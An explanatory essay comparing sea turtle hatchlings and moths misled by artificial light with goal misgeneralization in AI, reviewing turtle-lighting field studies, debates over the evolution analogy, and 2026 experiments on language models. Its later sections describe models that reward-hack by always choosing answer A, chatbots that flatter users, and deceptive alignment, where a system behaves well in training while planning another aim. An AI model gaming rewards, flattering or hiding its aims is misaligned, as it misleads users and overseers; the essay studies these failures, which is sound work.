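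Whether a hatchling goes astray depends on how strong the lamp is relative to the other cues. On a beach in Gabon, the dark silhouettes of stranded logs and eroded banks often offset the pull of artificial lights, and did so more effectively under a full Moon. In Pinellas County, hatchlings were less likely to go astray from nests on the upper part of the beach than from those in the middle, probably because even low dunes block some of the light from buildings.

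### Faint light and dark nights

Less is known about places with little light pollution. Wooley, Keiner and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Light on Orientation of Hatchling Loggerhead Sea Turtles*, looked for a level of light above which orientation suffers. They filmed hatchlings from 21 nests in South Carolina with an infrared camera and measured their direction, how widely their tracks spread and how fast they crawled. The clearest effect was that hatchlings crawled faster under moonlight than on beaches with either low or high light pollution. Since they were slow at both levels of pollution, the lack of moonlight may have mattered as much as the lamps. With so few nests, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on direction.

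Leatherback hatchlings can lose their way when there is too little light. Zlotnik's *Leatherback Sea Turtles Struggle to Find the Ocean on Moonless Nights* describes two experiments by Trail and Salmon of Florida Atlantic University. In the laboratory, they put hatchlings in a Y-shaped maze with a light in one arm and dimmed it until the hatchlings no longer chose that arm. Leatherbacks needed light 10 to 100 times as bright as loggerheads or green turtles did. On the beach, leatherbacks and loggerheads went almost straight to the sea under a full Moon. At new Moon, the loggerheads still did, but the leatherbacks often circled or crawled the wrong way.

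The leatherbacks eventually reached the water. In *Study finds why baby leatherback marine turtles can't 'see the sea'* (2022), Trail suggests that circling lets them recheck the direction before they go on. Their circling shows that hatchlings can become disoriented without a lamp nearby, although Trail notes that few beaches are entirely free of artificial glow. Salmon expects artificial light to disrupt leatherbacks more easily than other species because the natural cue is so faint to them.

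### Lights at sea

Hatchlings that reach the water switch cues and first swim into the waves, which near the shore almost always roll straight toward the beach. Farther out, they can hold their course by the Earth's magnetic field, but they have to acquire that course from an earlier cue. When Lohmann and Lohmann let hatchlings crawl about 4 m east or west toward a dim light and then put them in water in the dark, the hatchlings swam in the direction they had crawled. A long crawl in the wrong direction might therefore affect a hatchling's course at sea, at least when there are no waves to correct it.

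Artificial light can also attract hatchlings that are already swimming. In *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, Thums, Whiting and colleagues (2016) glued acoustic transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings in Western Australia and tracked them with 36 underwater receivers. They released half of the hatchlings in natural darkness after the Moon had set, and the other half while a 400-watt lamp shone from a moored boat. With the lamp on, 88% of the tracks headed toward it. Hatchlings also took longer to leave the tracking area, an average of 19.5 minutes instead of 15.8, which gives fish and sharks more time to catch them. The experiment covered only two nights, which differed from each other by more than the effect of the lamp, so the delay may vary a lot with wind and waves.

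### Shielding, dunes and amber light

Witherington and colleagues sum up their advice on lighting as "keep it long, keep it low, and keep it shielded." "Long" refers to wavelength, since hatchlings are less attracted to amber and red light. "Low" means dim, and shields keep light from reaching the beach. They give no safe brightness, because a lamp that does little harm under a full Moon may mislead hatchlings on a darker night. Their rule is that any lamp that a person standing on the beach can see is likely to cause problems.

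Changing the color alone is not enough. McNally and colleagues note that amber LEDs can still disrupt sea-finding, especially on moonless nights. Shields and barriers work on light of any color, but diffuse light can get around low or incomplete ones. In Pinellas County, 5 of the 23 nests with light barriers (22%) had disorientation events, compared with 36% of all nests. Twenty-three nests are too few to show that barriers work, and the comparison would understate their effect if staff had used them at the worst-lit sites.

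Dunes can help by blocking light from buildings and raising the landward horizon. Limpus and Kamrowski recommend reducing artificial light and, where necessary, reshaping the beach so that its lowest horizon is over the sea. But storms erode dunes, the plants on them may attract predators, and residents may object to losing their view of the ocean.

Conservation workers can also move nests to darker sand, but they miss some nests, and moving eggs kills at least a few. The new site may also change the sex ratio of the hatchlings, which depends on conditions in the nest. Near San Juan in Puerto Rico, community groups move nests and put up shades and tarps to protect hatchlings from the city's lights. According to the SWOT Report, Puerto Rico has had a law against light pollution near nesting beaches since 2008, but legal ambiguities and staff shortages have kept enforcement lax.

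## How the two cases are used in arguments about AI, and how far they fit

Explicit uses of either animal in writing about AI appear rare. The clearest is in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about the future of AI. Tegmark explains that animals cannot work out which action will leave the most offspring, so they follow rules of thumb that usually work well. His examples of these rules failing include bugs that fly into candle flames, rats that eat tasty poison, and moths lured into glue traps by the scent of females. A footnote gives the compass explanation, with the Sun in place of the Moon. The recordings by Fabian and colleagues count against that explanation, but a reflex that controls posture is also a rule of thumb, so Tegmark's general point still holds. He uses that point mainly to explain why people have many desires instead of the single goal of reproducing, and turns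 to machines afterward.

*Blinding the Night* (2025) is a web essay written in the persona of the naturalist Rachel Carson, who died in 1964. It compares hatchlings to neural networks that fit their training data too closely, and to image classifiers that fail when someone changes a picture imperceptibly. Neither comparison is about goals, and the second also fits poorly because a streetlight is easy to see.

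Most writers use humans as the example. The video channel Rational Animations presents people as a case of goal misgeneralization relative to evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* calls evolution the classic example, because the human sex drive was a reliable proxy for reproduction until people had contraceptives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument using squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, without needing to know why it helped. To store food as part of a plan to reproduce, a squirrel would need concepts of winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive before any brain with those concepts existed. Similarly, human taste for sweetness evolved when sweetness correlated with nutrition,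 and nutrition with reproduction, but today the tastiest foods are often unhealthy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to improve its score, is like evolution in favoring whatever mechanism most easily produces better behavior.

Beavers are another example, and they are closer to the hatchling. They plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. The beaver responds to the sound and misses the leak that the sound normally indicates.

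Their main AI example, chatbots that flatter users, is a less clear case of goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the reward is correct. If human raters reward flattery, the reward is wrong, and a model that learns to flatter has learned what its training rewarded.

### Matching the parts

The table compares both explanations of insects at lamps, the hatchling and the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin.

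| | Moth with a light compass | Insect with a dorsal light response | Hatchling turtle | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection process | Natural selection | Natural selection | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
| Selected outcome | Reproduction, helped by straight flight | Reproduction, helped by stable flight | Reproduction, helped by reaching the sea | Reaching the coin |
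| Rule | Keep a distant light at a fixed angle | Turn the back toward the brightest part of the view | Crawl toward a bright, low horizon | Keep going right |
| Old setting | The Moon is the main light | The sky is brighter than the ground | The horizon is usually brightest over the sea | The coin is always at the right-hand end |
| New setting | A lamp is nearby | A lamp is brighter than the sky | Buildings and streets are brighter than the sea | The coin is in a random place |
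| Result | Flies skillfully to the lamp | Orbits, stalls or turns upside down | Crawls steadily the wrong way, or circles | Skillfully passes the coin |

Moths and hatchlings fit the pattern of a proxy that fails after a distributional shift. They fit the definition of goal misgeneralization less well because it refers to an intended objective. Natural selection has no intentions, so reproductive success has to stand in for what a designer wanted. Conservation workers do want hatchlings to reach the sea, but they did not shape the hatchlings' behavior. The animals also inherit their rules, whereas the CoinRun agent learned its rule from experience.

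### Competence

A moth that steered by a light compass would fit the definition of goal misgeneralization well. It would fly as well as ever and hold its angle to the light accurately, but end up in the wrong place. This makes the compass explanation the neater illustration, though the evidence for it is weaker.

An insect with a dorsal light response is harder to classify. The reflex normally keeps the insect in the air, and an insect that stalls or inverts has lost control of its flight. An insect diving upside down would be succeeding if its aim were to turn its back to the brightest thing in view, but almost any reflex would count as competent by that standard. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose view was corrupted by changing the contrast. A lamp corrupts an insect's sense of "up" in much the same way.

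An insect orbiting a lamp is a borderline case of goal misgeneralization, because it keeps up its speed but makes no progress. Nobody seems to have applied the formal test from the CoinRun research to insects. But Fabian and colleagues simulated an insect using only a fixed mapping from observations to actions, and it still flew like the real ones, so attributing a goal to the insect adds little to the explanation.

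Hatchlings' failures can resemble either goal misgeneralization or capability failure. To confirm that their agents were pursuing a proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored them on the proxy itself, which they had never rewarded. A similar score for hatchlings would measure how directly they crawl toward the brightest low horizon. A misoriented hatchling, which crawls straight to a distant lamp, would score well, so its failure resembles goal misgeneralization. Disorientation resembles capability failure, because a hatchling that circles under the lamp would score badly.

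### A wrong aim or a false belief?

A misoriented hatchling has a goal in the behavioral sense, but little can be inferred from this about what happens inside it. AI researchers have the same difficulty with AI systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites an interview in which alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna says that the systems in the known examples may have learned a wrong heuristic instead of a wrong goal.

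If the hatchling does have a goal, we can describe its mistake in two ways. According to Scientific American's *The Lure of Light*, hatchlings "instinctively head toward the light," which makes the light their goal. But they might instead be trying to reach the sea and wrongly believe it is where the light is.

These descriptions lead to different predictions. A hatchling that only wants to find the sea should lose interest in lamps once it is swimming. Most of the swimming hatchlings that Thums and colleagues tracked headed toward a lamp instead, which suggests that the light itself attracts them. But a hatchling near the shore still has to find open water, and might mistake the lamp for a sign of it.

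Witherington's experiment with wax paper seems to support explaining the error as a false belief about where the sea is, because the setting Moon misled only the loggerheads that could not see shapes, and more information corrected the mistake. But a rule that weighs brightness against shape would produce the same result without any belief about the sea. The experiments do not settle whether the error lies in a belief or an aim, and a hatchling may have neither in any rich sense.

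People who use contraceptives differ from hatchlings because, as Tegmark points out, nobody has tricked them. They know how reproduction works and choose to avoid it. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization" for such cases, arguing that a primate can't misapply a concept of genetic fitness that never guided its choices.

Better information can help an AI system that has the right aim and a false belief, but a system with the wrong aim may use the same information to pursue that aim more effectively.

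### Who changes the setting

People, not the animals, installed the lamps that mislead turtles and insects. In the argument by Yudkowsky and Soares, much of the change comes from the system's own growing intelligence. Humans became clever enough to invent junk food and contraceptives, which let them satisfy old desires without the results that selection had favored. The two animal cases therefore illustrate what happens when the world changes around a system, but not what happens when a system becomes more capable and opens up options that its training never covered.

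The two cases also do not illustrate deception. Rational Animations connects goal misgeneralization with deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it understands that it is being trained and plans to pursue a different aim later. Hatchlings that crawl to the sea on dark beaches are not hiding another aim. They also do not resist correction. If a building's owner shields its lamps, hatchlings that can no longer see them will generally crawl to the sea.

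### Is evolution a good guide to AI training?

Critics of the comparison with evolution mostly discuss humans. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope objects that evolution did not train humans in one environment and then deploy them in another, because every person learns throughout life from rewards and errors. He describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of a similar system on different data, so differences in their behavior do not show how a trained AI system will act in a new setting.

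Pope also estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, assuming two per second, while natural selection makes one small adjustment per generation. Nearly all the learning takes place inside individuals, and evolution does not supervise it. AI developers do not normally train systems this way, so Pope expects no similar gap between what they train for and what they get.

Steven Byrnes replies to this kind of optimism in *Sharp left turn discourse*. He accepts that developers can hope to do better than evolution, and that a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful could guide an AI system in many new situations. But he worries that the motivation may not be robust enough to survive as the system repeatedly revises its concepts and ideas.

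Pope's objection is weaker when applied to turtles. A hatchling starts crawling within seconds of emerging, so it has almost no time to learn from rewards on the beach. On a lit coast, it uses a response that selection shaped on dark ones. This is much closer to training followed by deployment than the human case is. But because the hatchling has so little time to learn before it acts, it is a poor model for AI systems that keep learning after release.

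Kaj Sotala, another critic, argues that the traits evolution favors change with conditions, so genetic fitness is not a fixed target. For example, selection favors bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that produce neither in others. A developer who trains an image classifier keeps rewarding the same thing, so Sotala expects the classifier to be more likely to do what its training selected for. He accepts that old drives can have new effects in a new environment, but rejects the stronger claim that human history shows AI systems will, by default, depart catastrophically from their training.

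One answer to Sotala's point is that a proxy can fail even if the target never moves. The CoinRun agent received a constant reward for reaching the coin, yet it learned to move to the right. Hatchlings likewise always needed to reach the sea, yet they came to depend on the brightness of the horizon. Sotala's point is stronger against claims about how far behavior will drift, a question neither example can settle.

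Selective breeding is arguably a better comparison, because breeders choose what to select for. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano prefers it for this reason. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the current range of human behavior, though the method might fail far beyond it. Zack M. Davis presents the dispute in *The Standard Analogy* as a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia cites loyal dogs and meaty livestock as successes of breeding. She adds that AI developers have more control than any breeder, since they can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, while the only feedback in natural selection is which genes spread.

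Doomimir answers with breeding experiments that went wrong. Selecting for small insect populations produced cannibals that ate larvae, instead of insects that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbors lay fewer. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only breeders who have not thought carefully about what they are selecting for.

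A turtle breeder could apply Simplicia's advice by testing hatchlings under streetlights and breeding from those that still reached the sea. This would work only if the breeder thought of streetlights, or something similar enough, in advance. Selection also does not remove unwanted traits that don't affect the test results. A tiger's orange coat, for example, is conspicuous to people but not to much of its prey, which cannot easily distinguish orange from green.

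### Selection after the lamps arrive

Natural selection continues after the environment changes, so living in lit places is not quite like an AI's deployment. In *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution* (2016), Altermatt and Ebert tested whether moths had already adapted. They collected young spindle ermine moth caterpillars from ten populations, some in places with decades of light pollution and others under dark skies. They raised all the caterpillars in the same conditions and tested the adults with a lamp. Moths from the lit places were less likely to fly to it.

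The difference is probably inherited, because the moths had grown up in the same conditions, although they had spent their earliest days as caterpillars in different places. Altermatt and Ebert suggest that city moths may move less, which would help them avoid lamps but make it harder to find food and colonize new areas. If so, selection has replaced one imperfect rule with another. Any similar change would be much slower in sea turtles, which take decades to mature.

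### Evidence from language models

Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the evidence for goal misgeneralization in AI was weak. All the examples she found were demonstrations, and none had caused real-world harm. Researchers could not establish whether the systems had learned goals, and it was often hard to tell a wrong goal from a loss of capability.

*More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a case involving a language model. DeepMind's Gopher had to evaluate arithmetic expressions after seeing a few worked examples, in which the model asked the user for the values of unknown variables. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked redundant questions.

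Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a more thorough test in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate on every question, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

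Many models had learned to choose A. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose it 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, close to chance. The same model got about 67% right when trained on shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size did not reliably prevent it, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time.

Unlike hatchlings, which leave no record of where they think the sea is, the models produce written reasoning that helps to distinguish a wrong goal from lost ability. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters often worked out the correct number and then chose the wrong option, usually A. This happened on 19% of questions according to an automatic comparison of numbers and on 66% when another language model judged the reasoning, so the exact rate is uncertain. But the model clearly retained some of its mathematical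 ability.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers. The model had learned to favor an answer's position and showed no sign of favoring harm. In a separate test with one moral choice, it picked a harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A and never when it was B.

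Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered, but two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter versions still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. As with the ermine moths, further selection can change behavior without restoring the behavior a designer would have wanted.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a failure under even more controlled conditions. They taught a small model to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob." Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on A alone. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, because the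 model almost always answered as Alice after this training.

Their mathematical model explains this as a change in the weights of a mixture:

π<sub>w</sub>(y|x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>π<sub>i</sub>(y|x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π<sub>i</sub> is one of the component policies and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight. If policy i earns an average training reward of r<sub>i</sub>, the mixture earns Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>. When training can change only the weights, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum shrinks toward zero. If two policies tie for the maximum, the one that starts with more weight grows relative to the other. A policy that pursues the intended goal can tie with one that pursues a proxy, and the reward then does not favor the intended goal.

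In another experiment, the researchers labeled tasks by year. Training the model on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance for that year but not for 2027. If a developer kept retraining such a model on recent tasks, it would always underperform on later ones. The researchers had built the model to behave this way, and they caution that natural failures may look different.

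Some researchers also connect goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow subject makes it misbehave well beyond that subject. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses both as forms of unintended generalization. But many emergent-misalignment experiments train on bad examples, such as harmful advice. The math problems are a closer match for the hatchling, because choosing A was always correct until the researchers moved the answers.

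These experiments partly address Hadshar's doubts about telling a wrong goal from a loss of capability, since the models could still do the tasks they appeared to fail. Her doubts about real-world harm remain, because the researchers designed the training to produce the failures.
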